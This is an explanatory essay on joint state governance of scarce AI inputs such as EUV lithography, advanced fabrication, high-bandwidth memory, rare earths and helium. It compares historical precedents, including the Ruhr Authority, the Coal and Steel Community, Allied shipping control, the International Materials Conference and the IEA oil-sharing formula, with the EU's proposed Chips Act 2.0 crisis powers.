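# Joint governance by states of AI chips and other scarce inputs to AI

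## AI's scarce inputs and what it means to supervise them jointly

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on AI chips, processors that companies such as Nvidia design for data centres. Developers, the companies and laboratories that train and run the models, buy or rent thousands of these chips. Making the chips requires many materials, machines and factories. Several of these are scarce inputs, meaning that they come from few sources and their supply takes years to increase. A holder state is a state that has a large share of such an input in its territory or under its law. The Netherlands is one, because the only company that sells the most advanced chip-printing machines is Dutch. China is another, because its refineries produce most of the world's rare earths and nearly all of the world's gallium.

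No state holds every input to AI. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an opinion essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune by the China specialist Ryan Fedasiuk, supports the American-led supply coalition Pax Silica. It describes how US companies design the leading chips and build the leading models but need Taiwan to manufacture the chips, South Korea for memory, the Netherlands for lithography and Japan for specialty chemicals.

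Any holder can also withhold what it has. In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of one of those Dutch machines to China, and none has reached China since (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). China can likewise withhold minerals through its export controls. A German coatings firm in the supply chain for the same Dutch machines faced shutdown without Chinese rare earths, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*. In late November 2026 China's commerce ministry welcomed the EU's decision to take a Chinese company, Yusha Group, off a Russia-related control list. The ministry added, without naming any firm, that it was reviewing requests from European companies to come off China's own list (陈, 2026, *China begrüßt Aufhebung der EU-Sanktionen gegen chinesisches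 Unternehmen*).

Joint supervision is one possible answer to this mutual exposure. Under it, several states monitor, count or share out a resource by agreed rules, while each keeps legal authority over what lies on its territory. A transfer of sovereignty instead gives a common body the power to bind states, or firms within them, without their consent to each decision. European governments tried versions of both with coal and steel around 1950. Whether either could work for AI depends first on what the inputs are and how hard it would be to do without the states that hold them.

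### From the mine to the data centre

To make the wafers for AI chips, manufacturers reduce ordinary quartz to silicon, purify it, melt it in a crucible, pull a single crystal from the melt and slice the crystal into wafers. The scarce input is the much purer quartz used to make the crucible, which must not contaminate the melt. Most quartz of that grade comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Industry estimates of the town's share range from about 70 to 90%, and no official count exists.

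The equipment around the chip uses other minerals, with gallium going into power electronics, germanium into optical fibre, and rare earths into magnets, polishing powders and the coatings of chipmaking machines. The International Energy Agency put China's share of refined magnet rare earths at about 90% for 2024, and the US Geological Survey put its share of primary gallium at close to 99%. Many countries have the ore, but China dominates the refining, which other countries gave up because it was polluting and earned little.

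A lithography machine then prints the circuit onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the machine generates by firing laser pulses at tiny droplets of metal until they turn into plasma. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Low and colleagues count 5,100 ASML suppliers and more than 100,000 components in each machine. ASML has only one source for some of the mirrors, Zeiss SMT in Germany, according to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. An agreement on EUV machines would therefore be incomplete without Germany.

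Estimates of when China could replace ASML differ by a decade, mostly because they refer to different events. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed a Reuters report that China had assembled a prototype EUV machine with components from older ASML systems. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. At an industry fair in Shanghai, a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* estimated that the light source, which is only one part of a machine, was three to five years from market.

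Low and colleagues forecast large-scale commercial use, not just a working prototype, and anchor on the late 2030s. They base this on ASML, which shipped its first EUV tools in 2006 but whose customers began commercial production with EUV only in 2019. ASML is a single case, and China has an existing design to learn from, which ASML did not. Still, the date of large-scale commercial use is the one that matters for supervision, because a laboratory machine that prints a few chips would not let China walk away from an agreement about chip supply.

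TSMC of Taiwan is the main owner of the factories that use these machines, though its share depends heavily on how the market is defined. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, puts TSMC at about 90% of advanced-node fabrication, which AI chips require. This figure is the most relevant to whether TSMC could stop the supply of AI chips. Counterpoint Research (2026) gives it 75% of contract chipmaking of every generation in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects 44% for 2026 in a wider market that includes companies making chips they design themselves.

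A current AI chip cannot run at full speed without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. Three companies make HBM. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a step called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The parts lie side by side on a thin silicon layer full of wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*). In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield.

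The scarcest of these inputs changes from year to year. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 as a whole, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers went into phones, computers and other products. An agreement to share out advanced wafers would therefore mostly affect phones and laptops, whereas one covering HBM or packaging would affect little besides AI.

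TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later, and Zeng reports a target of 125,000. Memory supply has not kept pace. Another Epoch AI estimate puts memory's share of spending on AI chip components at 52% at the start of 2024 and 63% at the end of 2025. By August 2026, memory makers had reportedly settled much of their allocation for 2027 (Han, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, 2026). By October, SK Hynix had long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity and was warning that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). New plants come slowly, and one that SK Hynix is building for $13 billion should not start until 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat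 až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, 2026).

This forecast comes from a seller, which calls for some caution. According to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026), memory makers need to talk up their future profits. Ganglani notes that SK Hynix shares had lost about half their value since mid-year because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If it does slow, the shortage could end well before 2030. The contracts are more certain than the forecast, and they mean that governments wanting to share out memory in 2027 would find more than half of the leading producer's output already promised to private buyers.

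Chip factories also use helium, which cools wafers during processing and helps engineers find leaks in vacuum equipment. Helium is extracted with natural gas, and only some gas fields contain enough of it to be worth separating. The US Geological Survey estimates that the United States produced roughly two-fifths of the world's supply in 2024 and Qatar about a third. Liquid helium boils off in transit within weeks, so a factory cannot keep a large reserve in ordinary containers. An interruption in helium shipments would therefore affect a factory sooner than an interruption in gallium shipments.

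The servers that hold the finished chips need power. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, with the United States accounting for about 45% of that and China for about 25%. Electricity is scarce for developers mainly when they need several hundred megawatts at one site within a year or two, because connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than building it.

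| Input | Main holders | Latest share | Source of the share | Years for a newcomer to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined magnet rare earths | China | about 90% (2024) | International Energy Agency | 5 to 10 |
| Primary gallium | China | about 99% (2024) | US Geological Survey | 3 to 5 |
| High-purity quartz for crucibles | United States | 70 to 90%, uncertain | industry estimates | 3 to 5 |
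| Helium | United States, Qatar | about 40% and a third (2024) | US Geological Survey | 3 to 5, given a suitable gas field |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | all commercial machines (2026) | Low and colleagues | 10 or more |
| Advanced-node fabrication | Taiwan | about 90% (2025) | Epoch AI | about 5 with EUV machines, 10 or more without |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (Q2 2026) | Counterpoint Research | more than 4 |
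| CoWoS-type packaging | Taiwan | dominant, no exact figure (2026) | Koopmanschap and Barten | 2 to 4 |
| Power for data centres | United States, China | about 45% and 25% of data-centre use (2024) | International Energy Agency | 1 to 7, depending on the site |

The replacement times are less reliable than the shares. The EUV estimate draws on ASML's history, and the fabrication estimate on construction records. TSMC, an experienced company with access to every machine it wanted, announced its Arizona plant in 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, started in 2022 and aims for mass production in 2027. The ranges for minerals, quartz, helium and power are rough judgements, and replacement would be faster if a government disregarded cost. Still, after China cut rare earth shipments in 2010, Japan needed about a decade to reduce its dependence on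 them from around 90% to around 60%.

### Four properties that make hardware governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the most influential account of why governments that want to govern AI should look to hardware. It argues that computing power has four properties that make it easier to control than the data, algorithms and talent that also go into a model.

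Computing power is detectable because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building with heavy cooling and power lines. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres were in the largest size class, above 100 megawatts, in 2023. Computing power is also excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip busy with one task cannot do another. A published algorithm, by contrast, is very easy to copy, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Computing power is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up what each can do. Its supply is also concentrated in a few companies, for the reasons given above.

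Some of these properties are less dependable than others. Sastry and colleagues themselves point out that a data centre could be hidden underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal which programs run there. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, enough to run chips with the combined capacity of roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Supply can also become less concentrated. SK Hynix's share of the HBM market fell from 64% to 50% in a year, although most of the loss went to Samsung, also a South Korean firm. In DRAM, the broader class of memory to which HBM belongs, the Chinese company CXMT grew its share from 4% to 10% over the same year. This gives China no share of the HBM market yet, but a new HBM supplier would start by growing in DRAM.

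Sastry and colleagues applied their four tests to computing hardware, and the results are different for ore and power. Minerals do well on the simpler tests. A refinery is hard to hide, a holder can refuse to ship, and anyone with a scale and a laboratory can measure quantity and purity. Refining is as concentrated as anything in the chip industry. But minerals are hard to track after the first sale. World output of gallium is only some hundreds of tonnes a year, so a few containers make a large difference, and a trader in a third country can resell them without trace. A tonne of gallium is also a poor measure of AI activity, because it may end up in a phone charger or a radar. Governments could share out refined minerals among themselves, but doing so would teach them almost nothing about who is training which model.

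Electricity is the easiest input to measure, and a grid operator can cut off a customer in seconds. But its supply is too dispersed for a group of states to withhold it from an outsider, as they could with EUV machines. Every state generates power, and a developer who cannot get a grid connection can put gas turbines next to the data centre. In an agreement, electricity would be useful mainly as evidence, since a 50-megawatt draw at a building declared as a warehouse would be a reason to investigate.

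### How chips differ from ore

Most experience with international control of raw materials is with commodities like coal, tin and oil. Some differences between chips and these commodities help a supervisor, but one does not.

Manufacturers can give each chip a serial number, which would let authorities keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the chip from the factory to its present owner. Several proposals for chip registers rely on this. By contrast, gallium from two refineries becomes indistinguishable once it is melted together. AI chips can also be recognised by their design. According to the notes to a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices distinguish them from phone chips made in the same factories.

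Chips also have a useful life of only a few years, according to the same notes, whereas gallium in a warehouse keeps indefinitely. A large stockpile therefore protects a buyer less against an embargo on chips than against one on ore, because the chips fall behind with every new generation. Chipmaking machines, however, yield new chips for years, so the draft treaty presumes approval for sales of chips between members but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. Its drafters worry that a country could join, build up an industry with the other members' machines, and then leave.

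The difficulty is that inspections can expose secrets. An inspector of an ore shipment learns its weight and grade, which the buyer already knows, but an inspector in a chip factory may learn how the company gets its yields, and one with access to a running data centre may learn about a developer's model. Sastry and colleagues count the leakage of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the main risks of governing computing power. This information may be worth more to TSMC or a leading developer than the hardware, so their governments have reasons to refuse inspection even if they accept its purpose.

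### Who owns, who decides, who inspects

Proposals for "international control" of AI hardware often leave unclear whether they mean owning it, deciding how it is used, or inspecting it. Different parties can hold these powers over a single chip. For example, a chip in a Malaysian data centre may belong to a Singaporean cloud company that rents it to a developer in a third country. American export law may restrict who that developer can be, and only Malaysia can admit a foreign inspector.

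States already separate ownership from use when they grant or refuse an export licence, a government's permission to ship a controlled good to a given buyer or country. Chinese factories own the older lithography machines that ASML has sold them. The Dutch government owns none of the equipment, but its rules on further sales limit how far those factories can expand their most advanced production, as Low and colleagues explain.

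States can also agree to inspection alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that international inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure none leave. This requires no new technology, only the host state's permission. A state that grants it gives up some secrecy but keeps its chips and its right to decide what runs on them.

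Joint supervision can therefore consist of shared inspection alone, or it can also include rules on use that every member has agreed to. States begin to transfer sovereignty when a common body can decide on use over a member's objection. Ownership is largely independent of both joint supervision and the transfer of sovereignty, as the history of the Ruhr shows.

### From the Ruhr Authority to the Coal and Steel Community

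After the Second World War the Western Allies needed German coal to rebuild Europe but feared German steel, which had armed the country twice. In April 1949 Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to set up the International Authority for the Ruhr, based in Düsseldorf. Its main task was to divide the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German consumption and export. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany each had three of the council's fifteen votes, and each Benelux country had one. The occupying powers cast Germany's votes until West Germany joined, which Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had promised to do in November 1949.

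The Authority had a say over how coal and steel were used, but only for one country's output. It owned no mines. The Allies had put the coal and steel companies under trustees and left the final decision on ownership to a future German government. A different Allied body, the Military Security Board, searched for signs of rearmament.

In May 1950, drawing on a plan by the French official Jean Monnet, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed instead that France and Germany place their entire coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an arrangement other countries could join. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951, and it took effect in July 1952. The nine members of the High Authority took no instructions from governments, and their decisions bound companies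 directly, without national legislation. They could levy a charge on production, demand information from firms, check it and impose fines. Article 83 of the treaty left the ownership of the companies unchanged.

This was a limited transfer of sovereignty. Even in a body built to overrule governments, the governments kept the last word on the most painful kind of decision. The High Authority needed the assent of the Council, where the national ministers sat, to impose production quotas in a crisis. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, it asked for that assent and the ministers refused.

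The Community replaced the Ruhr Authority chiefly because the Authority bound only Germany. When the Bundestag debated the agreement under which Germany would join the Authority, the opposition leader, Kurt Schumacher, called Adenauer the chancellor of the Allies. The Authority also depended on the occupation, which was winding down. Washington wanted a strong West German economy, especially after the Korean War began in June 1950. France could see that its hold on Ruhr coke, which French steelworks needed, would not outlast Allied control. Schuman's plan gave France access to that coke under permanent rules and gave Germany equal standing. Adenauer also got the end of the Authority, which closed in 1952.

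An arrangement that let other states vote on only one holder's factories or refineries would have the Ruhr Authority's weakness, and would last about as long as the pressure behind it. The Community solved this by applying the same rules to every member, which is harder to do for AI. France and Germany both had coal and steel, so a common rule required similar concessions from each. The holders of AI's inputs each have something different. A rule on lithography machines would bind the Netherlands and a rule on refined gallium would bind China, and neither country could easily judge whether the other was giving up as much.

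### Permanent sovereignty over natural resources

On 14 December 1962, ten years after the Community began work, the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 1803 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. It declared that peoples and nations have a right to permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. Many of the Assembly's members had recently become independent, and foreign companies held their mines and oil fields. Under the resolution, a state may expropriate owners for reasons of public utility if it pays appropriate compensation, and it must observe in good faith the investment agreements it has freely entered into. Such resolutions do not bind states by themselves, but the International Court of Justice treated permanent sovereignty as customary international law in a 2005 judgment on the war in the Congo.

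Among AI's inputs, the principle covers ore, quartz, natural gas and the helium in it, but not EUV machines or chips, which are manufactured goods. A state's authority over these goods comes from its ordinary jurisdiction over its territory and companies, and in practice is no weaker than its authority over natural resources.

The resolution does not prevent joint supervision. A state that agrees to share out its gallium or admit inspectors to its refineries is using its sovereignty, as it does when it signs any other treaty. A common body with the powers of the High Authority would be a harder case. It could direct a member's mines only under a treaty that the member had ratified, and a later government could cite the word "permanent" to argue that it may withdraw its consent. Lawyers disagree about how good that argument is, given the general rule that states must keep the treaties they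 sign, but a mineral exporter that wanted to leave would make it.

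## Sharing out a short supply among states

When an input runs short, the states that depend on it can let buyers bid for what remains or agree on shares. Governments have tried sharing several times, mostly during wars and oil crises, with much the same procedure each time. Each member declares what it needs for the coming months. A common staff estimates how much will be available, which is nearly always less than the total declared. Members then reduce the declarations to shares, either by formula or by bargaining. National authorities carry out the allocation by giving orders to their own firms, because the common body has few or no ships or warehouses.

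How much sovereignty a member gives up depends mainly on whether a vote or an automatic rule can bind it to a share it objects to. Governments shared out ships in 1918 by bargaining among ministers, metals in 1951 by recommendation, and oil after 1974, at least on paper, by a formula fixed in advance.

### Ships, 1917 to 1919

In the First World War the Allies could buy more food, coal and munitions than they could carry. German submarines sank an average of 80 British ocean-going ships a month in the first half of 1917, up from 24 a month in 1916. By the end of 1917 Britain, France and Italy had 18 million tons of merchant shipping, down from 24.5 million before the war, and about 5.5 million of the remaining tons were in direct war service. These figures come from Arthur Salter's *Allied Shipping Control* (1921). Salter directed the requisitioning of British ships and chaired the permanent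 staff of the Allied Maritime Transport Council, so he was writing as an insider and assessing his own work.

At a conference in Paris that opened on 29 November 1917, Allied delegates considered and rejected an international board with full power over a common pool of ships. Neither Britain nor the United States was likely to hand over the ships that fed its people and supplied its army to a board that could outvote it. The delegates also expected the board's members to lose touch with the ministries that ran the ships. Salter adds that the board would have failed under either voting rule. If decisions had to be unanimous, it would have had no more power than an adviser, since each delegate would have opposed whatever his government disliked. If a majority could decide, it would have broken up the first time a government thought a decision unjust and did not trust the board enough to accept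 it.

The Allies instead set up a council of ministers, with two each from Britain, France and Italy and a delegate from the United States. It first met on 11 March 1918 and held only three more meetings before the Armistice in November. The council could not give orders to any member's fleet. It directly controlled only about half a million tons of shipping, which the Allies had chartered from neutral countries. But its members were the ministers responsible for shipping, food and munitions at home. If the British Shipping Controller agreed in the council to send ships for Italian coal, he then gave the order himself as head of his ministry.

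Twenty programme committees, each covering a commodity such as wheat, wool or timber, handled the declarations of need. Wherever possible, their members were the officials who controlled that commodity at home, so a French wool expert had to defend France's figures before British and Italian wool experts. To guide the committees, the council capped raw materials in August 1918 at the previous year's recorded consumption. In September the committees learned that every 5,000 tons they cut from a programme would allow another 1,000 American soldiers to reach France.

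The declarations were still unreliable. According to Salter, officials at every level padded their figures to give themselves a little margin. The numbers for ships and imports were normally exact, but those for stocks were almost always wrong, especially where private owners or farmers held the goods. The people who allotted the ships came to rely on experience to judge how far to discount each request.

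The Allies' first big test was supplying Italy with coal. Italy mined almost none and had imported about 440,000 tons a month in 1917 while using up its reserves. It asked for at least 690,000 tons a month, and Allied officials settled on 600,000. The Allies had too few ships to bring all of this from Britain, so France sent Italy some of its own coal, partly by rail, and Britain promised to replace it with coal shipped across the Channel. Over eight months the Allies dispatched 4.76 million of the planned 4.8 million tons to Italy. But British mines and French ports could not handle the replacement coal, and French coal imports fell to about 1.37 million tons a month from about 1.5 million the year before.

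Food came fully under the system only in September 1918. By the Armistice, enough ships had been arranged for the last four months of the year to meet about 95% of Italy's stated requirements, 98% of France's and 110% of Britain's. Salter counts this as a success, and it was one by the standards of the previous winter. Yet Britain, which supplied the spare ships, was also the only country to receive more than it had asked for.

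Britain's position also explains much of the members' discipline. Britain was the only member with ships to spare, so it could insist on a programme it considered reasonable by refusing tonnage for anything else. Salter concedes this and says the real test would have come in 1919, when the United States would also have been lending ships. He was confident the system would have passed, but the war ended first. The council soon lost its authority and broke up in April 1919. No state controls AI's inputs as Britain controlled spare shipping in 1918, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States can each hold up a different stage of production.

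### Metals and sulphur, 1951 to 1953

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, set off a rush for raw materials as governments rearmed and built up stockpiles. In January 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed international committees to deal with the shortages. The committees soon began work in Washington as the International Materials Conference. Each of the seven committees brought together the main producers and consumers of a group of commodities, such as copper, zinc and lead. More than two dozen countries took part.

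From the third quarter of 1951, the committees recommended each quarter how much each country should receive. They began with sulphur, tungsten and molybdenum and later added copper, zinc, nickel and cobalt. The committees for cotton and wool never allocated anything. The others put defence needs first and divided the rest mainly by past consumption. Governments could reject a recommendation, and those that accepted one carried it out through their own export licences, import controls and domestic rationing.

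Supplies recovered during 1952 and the conference closed in 1953. Its effect is hard to separate from that recovery, since competition for materials would have eased anyway as mines expanded and stockpiles filled. Still, producers and consumers kept agreeing on shares for about two years without any power to compel each other. The United States, by far the largest consumer, helped by being willing to limit its own purchases. A voluntary allocation of AI chips would depend on similar US restraint, because US companies buy most of them.

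### Oil since 1974

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands, and importing countries began to outbid one another. Thirteen importers met in Washington in February 1974 to plan a joint response. France and Norway attended but did not sign the resulting treaty, according to a note to the 1975 printing of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1975). The International Energy Agency (IEA) came into being on 15 November 1974, and its members signed the treaty in Paris three days later.

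The treaty is meant to settle members' shares before a crisis begins. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022) requires each member to hold emergency reserves equal to 90 days of its net oil imports, up from the original 60, and to have a plan ready for cutting consumption. If the group loses oil supplies equal to at least 7% of its normal consumption, every member must cut demand by 7%. If the loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. Members cover the remaining gap from their reserves and share out the oil that is still arriving.

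The treaty has a separate trigger for a shortage that affects one member, such as an embargo aimed at it. That member absorbs the loss up to 7% of its normal consumption, and the others supply the rest in proportion to their own consumption.

The agency's staff, the Secretariat, starts the process by finding that a shortage has reached one of these thresholds or soon will. Committees of national officials and then the Governing Board review the finding, each within 48 hours. The measures then go ahead unless the Board votes to stop them within another 48 hours. Members have 15 days to put them into effect, so the whole process should take a little over three weeks.

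A country that wants to stop the sharing, even the United States, therefore has to build a coalition. The 2022 text lists 30 members with three general votes each. Another 100 votes are divided according to oil consumption, with 42 going to the United States and 14 to Japan. Stopping a group-wide allocation takes 60% of all 190 votes, including at least 68 general votes, which requires at least 23 countries. Stopping help for a single member takes 27 countries.

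A member that votes against an allocation and loses must still supply the oil it owes. The treaty therefore transfers some sovereignty, but only to apply a formula that the member has already accepted. New obligations generally require unanimity. Each state carries out the measures under its own law. New Zealand, for example, passed the *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* to give its government and energy minister the necessary powers.

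IEA members did not activate the full sharing system in any crisis between 1974 and 2025. Sweden asked for help under the single-country trigger in 1979, and the agency handled the shortage informally. During the Gulf War in 1991, and in several later crises, members released oil from their reserves together and let the market distribute it. They did the same when war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, agreeing that March to release 400 million barrels, the largest joint release up to that point.

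A stock release is politically much easier than an allocation because it adds oil to the market, where buyers pay the going price, and nobody has to tell a company to send a cargo to another country. The formula may still have helped by requiring members to build the reserves. But nobody has seen it work under pressure, so only its design can serve as a model for chips.

### The oil formula applied to a chip shortage

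Suppose that three members, A, B and C, normally use 100, 60 and 40 units of AI chips a month, and that the group's supply falls by 10%, from 200 units to 180. The loss is between the 7% and 12% triggers, so each member cuts demand by 7%. The treaty calls the remaining demand "permissible consumption", which here is 186 units. Only 180 units arrive, so the group must take the other 6 from reserves.

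The treaty divides these 6 units in proportion to the reserve each member must hold. If those reserves are proportional to normal use, A draws 3 units from its reserve, B 1.8 and C 1.2. A member's supply right is its permissible consumption minus this reserve draw. A member with more chips than its supply right owes the excess to the others, and a member with fewer receives enough to make up its shortfall.

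| Member | Normal use | After 7% cut | From reserves | Supply right | Chips available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 93 | 3 | 90 | 110 | owes 20 |
| B | 60 | 55.8 | 1.8 | 54 | 50 | receives 4 |
| C | 40 | 37.2 | 1.2 | 36 | 20 | receives 16 |
| Total | 200 | 186 | 6 | 180 | 180 | 0 |

The assumption about reserves matters because the treaty bases reserve duties on net imports, not on use. The two are proportional only if all three members import the same fraction of what they use. If A instead makes all its own chips while B and C import all of theirs, A has no duty to hold a reserve, and B and C must draw the full 6 units from their reserves, 3.6 from B's and 2.4 from C's. A's supply right then rises to 93, those of B and C fall to 52.2 and 34.8, and A owes 17 units instead of 20. Adopted unchanged, the oil formula would therefore favour a holder state over the states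 that depend on it. It may be reasonable for the importers to accept this to get the holder to join, but they should know that they would receive less supply as a result.

If C alone loses 10 of its 40 units, the group as a whole loses only 5%, so the general trigger does not apply, but the single-country rule does. C absorbs 2.8 units, which is 7% of its normal use. A and B must supply the remaining 7.2 units, with 4.5 coming from A and 2.7 from B.

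### Why chips are harder to share than oil

The formula needs a reserve, and chips make a poor one because they go out of date quickly. The treaty also lets members count standby production towards their reserve duty. That would be better for chips if any plant were idle, but memory makers have already sold much of their future output. Governments could instead reserve the right to take over some computing time on chips already in use. This would avoid leaving chips to go out of date in storage, although data centre owners would want compensation for keeping the computing time available.

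Without a reserve, members would also lose the easy option of releasing stocks and letting the market distribute them, which the IEA chose in 1991, in 2026 and in several crises between. They would instead have to make the transfers that oil importers have avoided for half a century.

A chip shortage is in one way less urgent than an oil shortage, because chips already in data centres keep working when new ones fail to arrive, whereas oil is burnt once and a missing cargo soon means empty petrol stations. A chip shortage mainly limits growth, and states would find it much harder to agree on fair shares of growth than of current use. The oil treaty measures normal use over the most recent four quarters for which data are available, which suits a commodity whose consumption changes by a few percent a year. Under the same rule for chips, if C had planned to double its purchases from 40 to 80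 units to build its first large data centres, its right would still be 36. A formula based on past use protects states that bought early, so a state that entered the market late would have little reason to accept it.

The alternative is to ask members what they need, as the Allies did in 1918, but this encourages them to overstate their needs. In 1918, experts could at least check how much coal Italy's railways burned. Training a model has no comparable minimum, since developers can nearly always use more chips. Buyers of ordinary chips also tend to place duplicate orders during a shortage and cancel some of them later, which inflates apparent demand. Past use is difficult to inflate but favours incumbents, while declared need can take newcomers into account but is easy to exaggerate. Governments could combine the two, allocating most of the supply by past use and a smaller part to cases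 that a committee has examined.

Chips also differ from one another more than oil does. The oil treaty converts petroleum products into crude-oil equivalents and adds them up. Analysts similarly count chips in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, but this number doesn't show whether the recipient can use the chips. The glossary of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) includes four families under "AI chips": graphics processors, dedicated accelerators such as Google's TPUs, reprogrammable chips and chips built for a single purpose. A developer whose software runs on one family may need months to move to another. Even within a family, a large training run needs matching chips with fast connections between them, so 16 units collected from several owners may be worth less to C than they were to A.

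The Allies had a milder version of this problem, because a small coaster could not replace an ocean-going freighter. They assigned their neutral ships to routes by size. Ships of up to 1,700 tons took coal to France, while the largest took coal to Italy and then grain from America. Governments could likewise share out each type of chip separately, but each pool would then be small and might contain only one company's products. All the leading types of AI chip use high-bandwidth memory, which has three makers, so allocating memory would involve fewer incompatible products. Governments would still have to deal with different generations of memory and with memory customised for one buyer.

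Finally, the chips usually belong to companies or are already promised to them. The oil treaty relies on each government to make its oil companies cooperate. It is meant to preserve normal supply channels and commercial prices, and an industry board advises the agency during an emergency. An oil company can often meet its obligations by swapping one cargo for another. To redirect AI chips, a government may have to break a contract for a particular product, and the seller, the buyer and the factory are often in three different countries.

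Before the members could calculate any shares, they would have to agree on which state's supply each chip belongs to. A chip in Malaysia may be serving a developer in California. If the group counts it as part of Malaysia's supply, Malaysia could owe other members chips that its own companies never used. Counting it toward the United States, where the developer is based, would require rental records that cloud companies treat as confidential.

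### The crisis powers in the EU's Chips Act 2.0

The European Union is considering a law that would let its executive, the European Commission, override chip contracts in an emergency. The Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), published on 3 June 2026, would replace the first Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must both adopt the proposal before it becomes law. The first Act took about nineteen months to get from proposal to entry into force. The 2023 Act, which already contains a crisis mechanism, applies in the meantime.

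In the proposal's early warning stage, a national authority that learns of a serious risk to chip supply must alert the Commission. The Commission then calls a meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, which represents all the member states, to discuss countermeasures such as buying chips jointly. The Commission could also demand information from individual companies that sell into the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. Companies that join a planned platform for sharing supply-chain data would be exempt from these demands, and the Commission would ask the platform for aggregated data instead.

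The stronger powers are available only during a formal crisis stage. This requires a significant shortage that prevents the supply or repair of essential products badly enough to seriously harm critical sectors. If the Commission finds such a shortage, it can ask the Council to activate the crisis stage. The Council decides by qualified majority, which normally means 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The crisis stage can last up to a year, and the Council can extend it.

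During a crisis, the Commission could require any company in the chip supply chain to report its production capacity and current disruptions. A company that deliberately gave false information could be fined up to €300,000, or €50,000 if it is a small or medium-sized business. The larger fine is trivial for a leading chipmaker, so compliance would depend more on companies' willingness to obey the law than on the penalty.

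As a last resort, the Commission could also issue priority-rated orders, which oblige a factory to serve a particular customer first at a fair price. These would apply to plants with a special status under the Act and to companies that had accepted the condition in return for public money. They could also apply to a European company that another government had ordered to put its own customers first. The customers must belong to or supply a critical sector and must have tried to protect themselves against the shortage. A factory would not be liable for breaking other contracts to fill the order. If it refused the order, it could face penalties of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day, a much more serious penalty than the fine for false information.

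The third power is common purchasing. If two or more member states asked, the Commission could negotiate and sign contracts for every state that wanted to take part. It could also help finance production in return for a priority right to the output. The participating states would decide how to use what they had bought.

The Commission would direct supplies to hospitals, power companies or other critical users in trouble, wherever they were in the EU. Member states would have no supply rights like those in the oil treaty, so Germany would never owe chips to Spain under a formula. This avoids the argument over national shares. It also avoids the problem of interchangeability, because each order would name a specific product for a specific user.

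However, the orders would do little to secure AI chips for the EU. The European Commission states that the EU produces less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones. It hopes for a European plant that can make such chips, with pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Until then, a priority order could speed up delivery of a car chip from a subsidised factory in Germany, but it could not move an EU customer up the queue at a TSMC plant in Taiwan. Common purchasing might achieve more by combining European demand, though it would only add another large buyer to the queue.

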